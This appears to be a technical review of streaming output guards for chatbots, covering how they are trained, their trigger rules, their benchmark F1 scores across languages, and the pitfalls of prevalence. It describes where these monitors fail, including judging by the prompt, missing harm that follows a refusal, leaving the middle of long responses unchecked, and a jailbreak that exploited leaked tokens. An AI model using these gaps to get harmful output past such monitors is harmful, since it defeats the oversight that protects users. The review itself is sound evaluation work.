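The 8B StreamGuard was on time for 92.6% of the 813 responses. Its average F1 on six response sets was 81.9%, compared with 80.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in strict mode. On the safe responses in XSTest, its false positive rate was 4.5%, compared with 4.6% for Qwen's guard, although a guard that forecasts harm might be expected to interrupt more safe answers.

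### HaloGuard 2.0

HaloGuard 2.0, from Astroware AI, is an open streaming guard with 0.8 billion parameters. Like Qwen3Guard-Stream, it attaches a small head to a language model and estimates the probability of harm at each token of the response. It first reads a short policy and the user's prompt, but only as context.

The most useful part of the report on this guard explains what went wrong with the first version, which scored reasonably well on the usual tests even though it mostly ignored the responses it was supposed to check.

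#### Onset labels and the loss

For HaloGuard 2.0, the onset is the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe. If a response refuses first and then complies, the onset comes after the refusal. Tokens before the onset are labeled "safe", and the rest are labeled "unsafe".

In the first training corpus, a language model acting as judge quoted the first harmful passage in a response, and the developers searched the response for that quotation. They left a response out of the loss if two judges disagreed about it.

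The loss is a weighted average of the errors at each token:

L = Σ w_t · CE(y_t, p_t) / Σ w_t

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the guard's probability p_t is far from the correct label y_t. The weight w_t is normally 1, but it rises to 5 within 16 tokens of an onset that comes after some safe text, so training emphasizes the tokens that determine when the guard should act. In a 400-token response that turns harmful at token 200, the 33 tokens with the higher weight make up 8% of the response and 31% of the total weight.

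#### The trigger rule

A list of probabilities still has to become a decision. HaloGuard 2.0 stops the response at the first token where either of these is true:

- the token scores 0.975 or more
- the token and the one before it both score 0.70 or more.

Suppose the first five tokens of a response score 0.20, 0.72, 0.40, 0.71 and 0.74.

| Token | Score | 0.975 or more? | This token and the previous one both 0.70 or more? | Result |
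|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | No | No | Continue |
| 2 | 0.72 | No | No, the previous score was 0.20 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.40 | No | No | Continue |
| 4 | 0.71 | No | No, the previous score was 0.40 | Continue |
| 5 | 0.74 | No | Yes | Stop |

The guard triggers at the fifth token. With a simple threshold of 0.70, it would have triggered at the second token, even though the score dropped again immediately afterward.

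The two-token condition is the same idea as Qwen's confirmation. The single-token condition is there for very short answers. A harmful answer can be one word long, and a rule that needs a run of high scores could never catch it. Lenin and colleagues point out that average F1 hides this fault, because most test sets contain few such answers. (Their multilingual version has the fault, since it fires only after three consecutive tokens of at least 0.675.)

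#### The guard was judging the prompt

The developers used their matched-pair test to check whether the guard reads the response. The test has 332 prompts, each with one safe response and one that becomes harmful partway through. A guard that relied on the prompt alone would give both responses the same label and so get every pair wrong.

The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 was right on 13.9% of the pairs:

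| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Flagged only the harmful response | 13.9% |
| Flagged both | 45.8% |
| Flagged neither | 40.4% |
| Flagged only the safe response | 0% |

The guard appears to decide from the prompt rather than the response. It gave both responses the same verdict in 86% of pairs, and on the harmful responses its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm did. Lenin and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the last row, arguing that a guard that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards, and this one never does. That evidence is weaker than the 86% figure and not convincing by itself, because a very good guard would never get a pair backwards either.

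The developers found similar signs in the ordinary test sets. In an intermediate version of the guard, 37.4% of false positives came within the first three tokens of the response. The average score at the first token was 0.59 for safe responses that the guard later flagged and 0.24 for safe responses that it passed.

This could happen because only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the first corpus of training data had any safe text before the harm. Models that comply with a harmful request tend to start answering immediately. A guard can do well on such data by predicting from the prompt whether the response will be harmful and giving every token the same score.

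Judging the prompt instead of the response is a serious fault in an output guard. Such a guard will tend to be wrong whenever the prompt and the response should have different labels, and it adds little to an input guard.

Other streaming guards may well have the same problem, because their training data also comes largely from models that comply immediately. Testing them on the developers' pairs would be a good check, but the pairs came from the same process as HaloGuard's later training data, so a comparison would favour HaloGuard.

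#### The corrective data

The developers then wrote a second corpus of 106,043 responses based on an analysis of the first version's errors, some of which came from the six public test sets they later used to report progress. The errors included flagging "crack" when it meant a pastry and "shoot" when it meant photography, and missing harm that followed an initial refusal.

Every safe response in this corpus is paired with an unsafe response to the same prompt, with similar vocabulary and length. About half of the unsafe responses begin with safe text, such as a caveat or an overview, compared with 2.2% in the first corpus. The developers generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful text began. A separate judge checked both labels before a pair went into the corpus.

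#### Averaging the weights

In an early round, training the first version further on the corrective data lowered its macro F1 over the six test sets from 72.8% to 69.1%. Restarting training with the new data mixed into the original corpus gave 70.7%. The corrected guard relied less on the prompt, but its scores for safe and harmful responses had moved closer together, so no single threshold separated them well.

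The developers solved this by averaging the weights of the first version and the corrected one to produce the released guard. Macro F1 rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. Because they had chosen the trigger thresholds on the same test sets, the developers also chose thresholds on one half of the data and scored the other half, which gave a macro F1 of 83.3%.

The largest gains were on XSTest (17.4 points) and WildGuardTest (13.0 points). Most responses in those sets are safe, and many of them answer prompts that sound harmful. A guard that judges responses by their prompts gets these cases wrong, so the pattern fits the developers' explanation.

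But averaging also brought back part of the original fault. In an earlier round, the developers compared the equal average with the corrected model alone:

| Model | Macro F1 | Onset recall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 81.0% | 47.6% |
| Corrected model alone | 76.3% | 72.6% |

Onset recall measures how well the guard catches harm that begins partway through a response. Averaging raised F1 by 4.7 points but lowered onset recall by 25 points, which is not obviously a good trade for a guard meant to stop responses midway. F1 rose despite the lower onset recall because most harmful responses in the test sets are harmful from the start. Lenin and colleagues suggest that a deployer who cares more about early detection might prefer a mixture closer to the corrected model.

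They do not report how the released guard performs on the 332 matched pairs, so it is unclear from the 83.6% figure how much the guard still relies on the prompt.

#### Speed

On one Nvidia H100 chip, the guard takes 22.2 ms to score the next token of a single response and 23.7 ms to score the next token of 64 responses at once. The developers' figure of 0.37 ms per token per stream is the 23.7 ms divided by 64.

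The 0.37 ms is a good measure of the computing power each response uses, but scoring each user's token still takes 23.7 ms. This usually causes no delay, because the guard can check one token while the chatbot writes the next, but it limits the guard to about 42 tokens a second. If the chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, the guard would be about two seconds behind by the end of a 600-token answer. The developers expect better software to shorten the step considerably, at least for a single response.

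The guard's time per token hardly changes as the response gets longer. The developers trained it on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, so for longer responses it scores one stretch from the start and another from the end. Together these cover roughly 4,000 tokens, so part of the middle could go unchecked in a much longer response.

### A guard without token labels

Most of these methods must identify which tokens in a training response are harmful, which takes many model calls or careful data generation. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that this step is unnecessary. They reason that if an ordinary guard can judge a finished response correctly, signs of harm must build up inside the guard as it reads, and the only remaining task is to find them.

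They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any token, and many of them correspond to a recognisable idea. The method has three steps:

1. Run the guard and the autoencoder on a collection of safe and unsafe responses, and record the highest value each feature reaches in each response.
2. Give each feature a score for how well it separates the two groups, and keep the best ones, typically 32.
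3. While a new response arrives, multiply each chosen feature's value by its score and add up the results. If the total passes a threshold, stop the response.

The score in the second step is the difference between the feature's averages in unsafe and safe responses, divided by the sum of its standard deviations in the two groups. For example, a feature that averages 3.0 in unsafe responses and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.0, scores (3.0 − 0.5)/(1.5 + 1.0) = 1.

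The method, which Fang and colleagues call training-free, still needs labelled responses and a trained autoencoder. But changing the policy would mean choosing new features rather than retraining the guard.

#### How well does it work?

NExT-Guard averaged 84.3% F1 on three sets of responses, compared with 77.0% for Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream, the next-best streaming guard. The whole lead comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8% and Qwen3Guard scored 63.7%. On the other two sets, NExT-Guard averaged 1.6 points less than Qwen3Guard.

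The SafeRLHF result is also odd because the features come from inside the ordinary Qwen3Guard-8B, which scored 63.2% on the same set. It seems unlikely that the guard contained such good information about harm but its verdicts didn't reflect it. The researchers chose the features using labelled examples from public safety datasets, so the selection may reflect SafeRLHF's definition of harm.

Annotators marked the first harmful token in 300 responses, and Fang and colleagues compared those positions with where each guard first flagged harm. NExT-Guard's flags followed roughly the same distribution as the human marks, while Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and another streaming guard tended to flag too early. The researchers think these two guards react to isolated keywords. The guards would also flag early if they were judging the prompt, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

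This evidence is also limited because the researchers chose responses in which the harm was easy to locate. In addition, NExT-Guard could match the overall distribution while firing too early in some responses and too late in others.

The approach may also work with models that were not trained as guards. Features from the middle and later layers of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, gave F1 scores of 80% to 85%. Features from an early layer scored about 20 points lower.

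### Holding back a few words

Even a good streaming guard lets some harmful text reach the user if it fires after that text begins. An application can prevent this with a buffer, which holds back the most recent tokens until the guard has scored the ones that follow. If the harm begins at token 100 and the guard fires at token 112, a 20-token buffer hides all of it, while a 5-token buffer lets the user see about seven harmful tokens.

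At 50 tokens a second, a 40-token buffer delays the start of the answer by only 0.8 seconds, and the text then appears at its normal speed. Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer to deployers who can't accept any text with the most severe harms reaching the user. The buffer only helps if the guard flags harm soon after it begins, so it wouldn't be enough for a guard that misses harm in the middle of a response.

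#### One sentence at a time

SentGuard, a guard model with 4 billion parameters, checks each sentence, together with everything before it, while the chatbot writes the next one. The user sees each sentence only after it passes. A sentence usually contains enough meaning to judge, and checking whole sentences means the guard runs far less often than one that scores every token.

Yu and colleagues trained their guardrail classifier on responses cut off at different sentences, with more cuts around the point where harm first appeared. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. On WildGuardTest, it caught 88.7% of unsafe responses within the first two sentences, compared with 52.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream. Their false alarm rates were similar, at 4.5% and 4.0% respectively.

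This measure counts sentences from the start of the response, not from where the harm begins. If the harm begins in the fifth sentence, a guard gets credit for flagging the second, before anything harmful has been written. The false alarm rate shows that SentGuard doesn't flag everything early, but a test with matched pairs would be needed to show that it isn't relying on the prompt.

#### Going back and trying again

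A buffer also lets the application replace a harmful passage without the user noticing. The Qwen team tested this with a method called CARE. When Qwen3Guard-Stream flags something in a 40-token buffer, the application deletes the hidden text, returns to an earlier point and steers the chatbot toward a safer continuation. It can retry up to five times.

The team tried this with a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, on a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts. The share of responses that WildGuard rated safe rose from 64.7% to 95.7%. With Qwen3-235B, a stricter judge, the share rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and ratings of answer quality also rose. Users would have waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The average wait should be much shorter in ordinary use, because few responses would need a second attempt.

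Stopping a response midway works only if the application halts output as soon as the guard flags it. During the attacks on Anthropic's 2025 prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output guard had flagged the harmful content.

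## How do open guards score, and on which tests?

Most reports on output guards give F1 scores on the same six sets of English responses. No open guard scores highest on all six, and a guard's score on the same set can change by ten points or more when a different team runs the test.

### The six English tests

The table shows the versions Lenin and colleagues used for HaloGuard 2.0. The last column gives the F1 a guard would get by flagging every response, as a baseline for the scores below.

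| Test | Responses | Unsafe | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 55.2% | 71.1% |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 57.4% | 72.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 48.5% | 65.3% |
| XSTest-Response | 446 | 17.5% | 29.8% |

HarmBench pairs harmful requests with chatbots' answers and a label for each answer. It mainly tests whether a guard detects that the chatbot has complied. The safe half of the answers seems easy, since HaloGuard 2.0 flagged none of them.

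BeaverTails and SafeRLHF contain questions and answers that people have labeled for safety, covering a wide range of harms. More than half of the answers are unsafe, so flagging too much lowers a guard's F1 score less than it would on tests with a smaller share of unsafe answers.

WildGuardTest includes jailbreaks and conversations from real use. Five in six of its responses are safe, and many of those are refusals or harmless answers to harmful prompts, so the test reveals when a guard labels a response based on the prompt rather than the response itself.

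Aegis 2.0 tests how well a guard's labels match NVIDIA's taxonomy, which is broader than most. XSTest-Response contains answers to prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, so it shows whether a guard wrongly flags text because of alarming words. It has only about 78 unsafe responses.

SafeRLHF supplies almost half of the 12,347 responses in the six test sets. But developers usually average the six F1 scores with equal weight, so XSTest-Response counts as much as SafeRLHF, which is 13 times its size.

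### How eight guards compare

The next table gives F1 scores on responses, in percent, for eight guards. Lenin and colleagues tested their own guard and took the other scores from two earlier reports, listed in the last column. Qwen3Guard is in strict mode.

| Guard | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | WildGuardTest | Aegis 2.0 | XSTest | Average | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
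| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 63.7 | 88.9 | 68.9 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| NemoGuard (8B) | 81.4 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 78.1 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (4B) | 85.3 | 63.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 80.2 | *Shieldstral* |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 93.8 | 80.9 | *Shieldstral* |
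| WildGuard (7B) | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 83.2 | 94.7 | 81.4 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Shieldstral (3B) | 87.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 80.4 | 87.2 | 93.5 | 82.5 | *Shieldstral* |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 78.9 | 86.1 | 92.1 | 83.57 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8B) | 96.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 71.9 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 83.63 | Lenin and colleagues |

Five different guards lead on the six tests. HaloGuard 2.0 is first on HarmBench and SafeRLHF but last on XSTest and second to last on WildGuardTest. gpt-oss-safeguard is first on WildGuardTest and second to last on Aegis 2.0.

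Some guards lead on tests that their own developers built or labeled. NVIDIA's NemoGuard comes first on Aegis 2.0, which is also NVIDIA's, and WildGuard comes first on XSTest-Response, whose response labels come from WildGuard's developers. This connection doesn't always help, since WildGuard ranks only sixth on WildGuardTest.

#### The SafeRLHF problem

HaloGuard 2.0's narrow lead in the average depends on SafeRLHF, where it is 11.2 points ahead of the next guard. That comparison is probably unfair, because Mistral's team used 2,000 SafeRLHF responses, while Lenin and colleagues used 5,978. On the larger version, flagging every response would give an F1 of 71.1%, which is higher than any of the other seven guards scored. It seems unlikely that all seven would do worse than that on the same responses. Their scores more likely come from a version with a smaller share of harmful responses,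 where a high F1 is harder to get.

With SafeRLHF excluded, Shieldstral has the highest average, at 86.6%, followed by Qwen3Guard-8B (86.2%), WildGuard (84.8%), gpt-oss-safeguard (84.3%) and HaloGuard 2.0 (84.0%). HaloGuard 2.0's score is good for a guard with 0.8 billion parameters that has to judge responses before they are complete. However, its developers used errors from these tests when they wrote its corrective data, so it may do less well on new text.

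#### The same guards in another lab

*YuFeng-XGuard* also reports scores for many of these guards. Each cell below lists the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* score first and the *YuFeng-XGuard* score second.

| Guard | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 68.6 / 69.8 | 63.7 / 64.7 | 66.4 / 60.1 | 88.9 / 89.3 |
| NemoGuard | 78.5 / 78.7 | 87.6 / 85.4 | 77.5 / 70.8 | 86.2 / 85.0 |
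| WildGuard | 84.4 / 83.8 | 83.2 / 82.7 | 75.4 / 71.5 | 94.7 / 91.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 86.6 / 86.5 | 86.1 / 86.2 | 78.9 / 76.5 | 92.1 / 82.2 |

The BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0 scores agree to within about two points, so these two tests seem fairly reproducible. On WildGuardTest, all four guards scored 2.4 to 6.7 points lower the second time. On XSTest, Qwen3Guard-8B lost almost ten points and dropped from second of the four to last. PolyGuard-Qwen fell even further on XSTest, from 63.4% to 35.2%. The reports don't explain the differences, which could come from the data, the software or the instructions each team gave the guards.

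A policy-adaptive guard's score also varies with the policy it is given. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 93.8% on XSTest in Mistral's test, but 76.9% when the YuFeng-XGuard team gave it the labelling rules behind their own training data.

Those rules helped on other tests. On responses from S-Eval, the benchmark behind YuFeng-XGuard's taxonomy, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 86.9%, compared with 78.5% for Qwen3Guard-8B and 43.1% for WildGuard. Only the two YuFeng-XGuard models did better. gpt-oss-safeguard also beat every guard outside the YuFeng-XGuard family on two related tests. One uses responses to jailbreaks, and the other checks whether a guard lets through constructive answers to risky prompts, where WildGuard scored 25.7%. As far as the report shows, gpt-oss-safeguard had no special training on S-Eval's taxonomy, so much of the gap on these tests probably comes from having access to the policy.

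### Are responses harder to judge than prompts?

Three of the six tests also have labels for prompts. Lenin and colleagues find that, on all three, their HaloGuard 2.0 scores lower on responses than their HaloGuard 1.0 does on prompts. The gap is largest on WildGuardTest, with 71.9% on responses and 95.9% on prompts.

However, these are two different models with different training data. A guard that classifies both prompts and responses gives a fairer comparison. Each table cell gives F1 on prompts, then on responses. The last four rows come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

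| Guard | HarmBench | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 / HaloGuard 2.0 (both 0.8B) | 98.7 / 96.4 | 87.9 / 83.5 | 95.9 / 71.9 |
| WildGuard | 98.9 / 86.3 | 80.7 / 83.2 | 88.9 / 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 100.0 / 87.2 | 86.1 / 86.1 | 88.9 / 78.9 |
| NemoGuard | 75.2 / 81.4 | 86.8 / 87.6 | 81.6 / 77.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 97.2 / 83.3 | 70.6 / 63.7 | 73.0 / 66.4 |

On WildGuardTest, every guard scores lower on responses than on prompts, but by 4 to 14 points rather than 24. Aegis 2.0 shows no consistent gap. HarmBench is a poor test of this gap because all its prompts are harmful requests, so a guard can't lose points for false alarms on them.

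Part of the 24-point gap on WildGuardTest comes from the mix of examples. About 44% of the prompts are harmful, compared with 16.7% of the responses. HaloGuard 2.0 misses 30.1% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 4.9% of the safe ones. If 44% of the responses were harmful, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 79%, so the mix accounts for roughly 7 of the 24 points, independent of the guard's ability.

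The rest probably reflects a harder task, at least for this guard, which missed about 85 of the 282 harmful responses. Lenin and colleagues explain that adversarial prompts are easy to flag but harmful responses to them are easy to miss. The labels may also contribute, since annotators agreed less about harm in responses than in prompts.

A good score on prompts is therefore weak evidence that a guard will do well on responses. In the Qwen team's comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen had the highest average on prompts among the seven guards from other developers, at 87.0%, but it averaged only 74.0% on responses, behind WildGuard and NemoGuard. Artificial Analysis compared guards only on prompts, so its results aren't enough to choose a guard for outputs.

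### Other languages

The main multilingual test for responses is PolyGuardPrompts, which contains 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages. About one response in six is unsafe. The table gives F1 in percent. The last row comes from Lenin and colleagues, and the others come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. For each language, the table shows Qwen3Guard's score in whichever mode did better.

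| Guard | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | All 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 53.4 |
| WildGuard | 74.5 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 44.4 | 63.5 |
| NemoGuard | 76.9 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 69.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 77.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 78.9 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| HaloGuard 2.0-Poly (0.8B) | 87.1 | 88.4 | 83.5 | 82.7 | 83.1 |

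Qwen3Guard-8B's scores vary little across these languages, while WildGuard scores 30 points lower in Arabic than in English. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0, has the highest average. It is weakest in Hindi (64.2%) and Thai (73.9%).

In Hindi, the guard misses 22.2% of harmful responses and flags 12.8% of safe ones, compared with 4.6% and 4.7% in English. Because most of the responses are safe, those rates imply that about 45% of its flags are false alarms in Hindi and about 20% in English.

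#### Does the multilingual lead hold up?

There is reason to doubt the 83.1%. PolyGuardPrompts is a translation of WildGuardTest, as Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) note in *SalamahBench*, which introduces an Arabic safety benchmark. Its English part should therefore be almost the same test, and the other five guards in the table score within a point of their WildGuardTest results on that part. But HaloGuard 2.0-Poly scores 87.1% on it, while the English HaloGuard 2.0 scores 71.9% on WildGuardTest.

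The two versions have different training data, which could explain some of this. The multilingual one was trained on PolyGuardMix, much of which is a translation of WildGuard's training set. Its developers then corrected it with new examples based on its failures on the PolyGuardPrompts test, and its average rose from 64.9% to 83.1%. They checked that PolyGuardMix contains none of the test's prompt-response pairs, so the guard didn't memorise the answers from there. But a guard corrected for its mistakes on a test will usually do better on that test than on new text.

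#### Toxic language and Arabic

RTP-LX tests whether guards detect insults, slurs and other toxic language. Some guards score far lower on its Arabic prompts than on its English ones. WildGuard's F1 falls from 93.9% in English to 17.3% in Arabic, and NemoGuard's from 95.4% to 21.1%. If WildGuard raised almost no false alarms, an F1 of 17.3% would mean it caught only about one in ten toxic Arabic prompts. Guards with multilingual training lose much less. PolyGuard-Qwen falls from 91.2% to 84.9%, and Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode from 92.1% to 88.4%.

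Scores here depend on the policy as well as the language. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard-8B gets 74.8% in English and 43.5% in Arabic, so it evidently treats many of these prompts as borderline. Lenin and colleagues leave RTP-LX out of their tests because, under HaloGuard's policy, a rude response is safe if it gives no harmful help.

The results for prompts also don't carry over to responses. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, WildGuard averages 50.8% on RTP-LX prompts across languages but 80.1% on RTP-LX responses. Mistral's *Shieldstral* combines RTP-LX with PolyGuard's test and shows the same pattern in Arabic:

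| Guard | English prompts | Arabic prompts | English responses | Arabic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.9% | 51.5% | 65.8% | 56.5% |
| WildGuard | 91.4% | 33.5% | 86.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, average of both modes | 85.6% | 74.6% | 87.7% | 87.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 88.7% | 83.1% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 87.7% | 83.9% | 89.3% | 88.6% |

The last three guards score about as well on Arabic responses as on English ones. Shieldstral scores 55.5% on Indonesian prompts and 94.1% on Indonesian responses, so the prompt scores could badly mislead a company choosing an output guard.

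These Arabic scores may not apply to the Arabic that people use with a chatbot. Modern Standard Arabic is mainly for formal and written use, and most everyday conversation is in regional dialects. Abdelnasser and colleagues therefore translated each of 8,270 harmful prompts from the standard language into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. A chatbot's safety in the standard language didn't predict whether it would be more or less safe in a dialect, or by how much. Their benchmark tests chatbots, but there is no obvious reason why guards would be unaffected.

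They also criticise the Arabic part of PolyGuardPrompts because the translation model refused to translate some of the English prompts, and the usual count of 754 harmful Arabic prompts includes those refusals. If a refusal is labelled harmful, a guard loses points for correctly letting it pass. Most RTP-LX prompts are fragments for a model to continue, so RTP-LX is a weak test of how guards handle requests for dangerous help.

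#### Chinese

Qwen3Guard scores almost as well in Chinese as in English. On a Chinese translation of WildGuardTest's responses, the 8B version scores 77.7% in strict mode, compared with 78.9% on the English original. WildGuard drops from 75.4% to 69.8%, and Llama Guard 4 from 66.4% to 54.1%.

In 2026, Yu and colleagues reported that their Chinese guard, CHILLGuard-8B, scored 89.8% on their own test of 51,745 samples, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3Guard-8B. But the test contains only prompts, and the process used to create it also produced much of CHILLGuard's training data.

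On three sets of Chinese responses, CHILLGuard-8B averages 79.2%, behind the much older Llama Guard 3 at 83.3%. This contradicts the researchers' statement that their guard consistently beats all others on both prompts and responses.

Some of the other scores in that comparison look wrong. Qwen3Guard-8B averages 59.1% on the response sets in strict mode, while the 0.6B version of the same guard averages 80.4%. The Chinese responses from PolyGuard's test make it possible to compare the two reports directly:

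| Guard | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 70.4% | 71.7% |
| WildGuard | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, strict | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.8% | 74.9% |

The reported scores match to within about a point for three guards and differ by 12 and 22 points for the other two. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the Qwen team's score is more believable, because the YuFeng-XGuard team got a similar one (78.0%) across all 17 languages. Yu and colleagues may have run the larger Qwen guards incorrectly or misread their output. Llama Guard 3's first place is doubtful for the same reason. So for Chinese responses, the evidence favours Qwen3Guard over CHILLGuard, although CHILLGuard may well be better for prompts.

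### Text that includes the model's reasoning

Some applications show users the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This text is long and informal, and it can discuss a harmful request at length before the model refuses. A guard trained only on finished answers may misclassify it.

The Qwen team built a test for this, called "Think". They gave prompts from the BeaverTails test set to several reasoning models and had people label the resulting reasoning and answers. The table compares F1 on ordinary BeaverTails responses with F1 on Think, using the scores in *YuFeng-XGuard*, which covers the most guards.

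| Guard | BeaverTails | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 69.8% | 61.0% |
| NemoGuard | 78.7% | 69.2% |
| WildGuard | 83.8% | 71.0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 86.5% | 84.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 83.0% | 86.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 85.0% | 87.3% |

Llama Guard 4, NemoGuard and WildGuard score 9 to 13 points lower on reasoning text than on BeaverTails, while the others stay within about three points. The comparison is rough because different models wrote the two sets of responses and the share of harmful text may differ. The Qwen team's own scores are similar, except that NemoGuard gets 77.9% on Think.

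Qwen3Guard's training data includes reasoning from several models, which presumably helps. The Qwen team also designed the test, but that alone doesn't explain the result, since two guards from other teams beat Qwen3Guard-8B on it. Size doesn't explain the differences either, because the smallest guard in the table scores highest.

HaloGuard 2.0 has no score on Think. Lenin and colleagues trained it only on final answers and say that covering reasoning would require new training data. Reasoning text could be especially hard for a streaming guard, which might stop a model that is still reasoning towards a refusal. Qwen3Guard-Stream doesn't seem to have this problem, at least on this test. Its 4B version scores 85.4% on Think in strict mode, compared with 84.0% for the ordinary 4B guard. Think is the only one of the Qwen team's seven English response sets on which the 4B streaming version scores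 higher.

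## What does an F1 score hide?

Developers have good reasons to report F1. It requires only a label for each response, so it works even for guards like WildGuard that don't give a score. A guard that lets everything through gets an F1 of zero, and one that flags too much loses precision, which lowers its F1. *ExpGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard for finance, health care and law, calls F1 "a robust summary of balanced performance", and *TRACE* calls it a "reliable indicator" of correct judgments. If two guards label the same responses under the same policy, a clearly higher F1 is decent evidence of a better guard.

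Most of the trouble comes from carrying the number somewhere else, such as to another test set, another policy or a live product.

### How common harm is

Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 catches 197 of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest, misses the other 85, and wrongly flags 69 of the 1,407 safe ones. Its F1 is (2 × 197)/(2 × 197 + 69 + 85), or 71.9%.

Suppose a company runs this guard on a million responses, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guard still misses 30.1% of harmful responses and flags 4.9% of safe ones. It would catch about 699 harmful responses and raise about 48,951 false alarms. Only 1.4% of its flags would be correct, and its F1 would be 2.8%.

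If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)f)

The table applies these formulas to HaloGuard 2.0's error rates on WildGuardTest.

| Share of responses that are harmful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.4% | 80.0% |
| 16.7% (WildGuardTest) | 74.1% | 71.9% |
| 5% | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
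| 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The precision formula also works in practice. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports on a detector unrelated to chatbots. Its precision was 100% and 91% on two datasets made up mostly of positive cases. On a third dataset, where 10.5% of cases were positive, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. Precision is not a fixed property of the detector, so the average from the first two datasets, 95.5%, would have been a very poor estimate for the third.

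The low precision in the last row of the table depends on two assumptions. One harmful response in a thousand is only an illustration, and the real share will vary between products. The 4.9% false positive rate is also probably too high for ordinary traffic, because many of the safe responses in WildGuardTest answer prompts that sound harmful. If the guard flagged only 0.49% of safe responses, its precision would still be only 12.5%, or seven false alarms for every correct flag.

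False positive rates vary a lot with the kind of safe text. *HarmAug-Guard*, a page in Mozilla's software documentation, gives results for a small guard of that name. The guard wrongly flagged 3.6% of the safe items in XSTest and 28.8% of those in OR-Bench, although both sets of items are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The high rate on OR-Bench could not be inferred from the guard's F1 on WildGuardMix, which was 95.8%.

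#### Better error rates, lower F1

Prevalence can also mislead people who compare scores from different tests. The English and multilingual versions of HaloGuard 2.0 have nearly the same F1:

| | English version, six tests | Multilingual version, PolyGuardPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 83.6% | 83.1% |
| Safe responses flagged | 14.3% | 6.1% |
| Harmful responses missed | 19.5% | 7.5% |
| Share of responses that are harmful | 48.5% | 16.6% |

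The multilingual version has less than half the error rate of the English one on both counts, but its F1 is slightly lower. With so few harmful responses in PolyGuardPrompts, even a modest false positive rate produces a lot of false alarms compared with the number of correct flags. (This doesn't make it the better guard, because the two versions had different tests to pass.)

Every guard in a single test faces the same prevalence, so prevalence doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the ranking may change on a test with a different prevalence. Suppose guard A catches 95% of harmful responses and flags 15% of safe ones, while guard B catches 75% and flags 2%. If half the responses are harmful, A has the higher F1, at 90.5% to B's 84.7%. If only 1% are harmful, B has the higher F1, at 40.2% to A's 11.3%.

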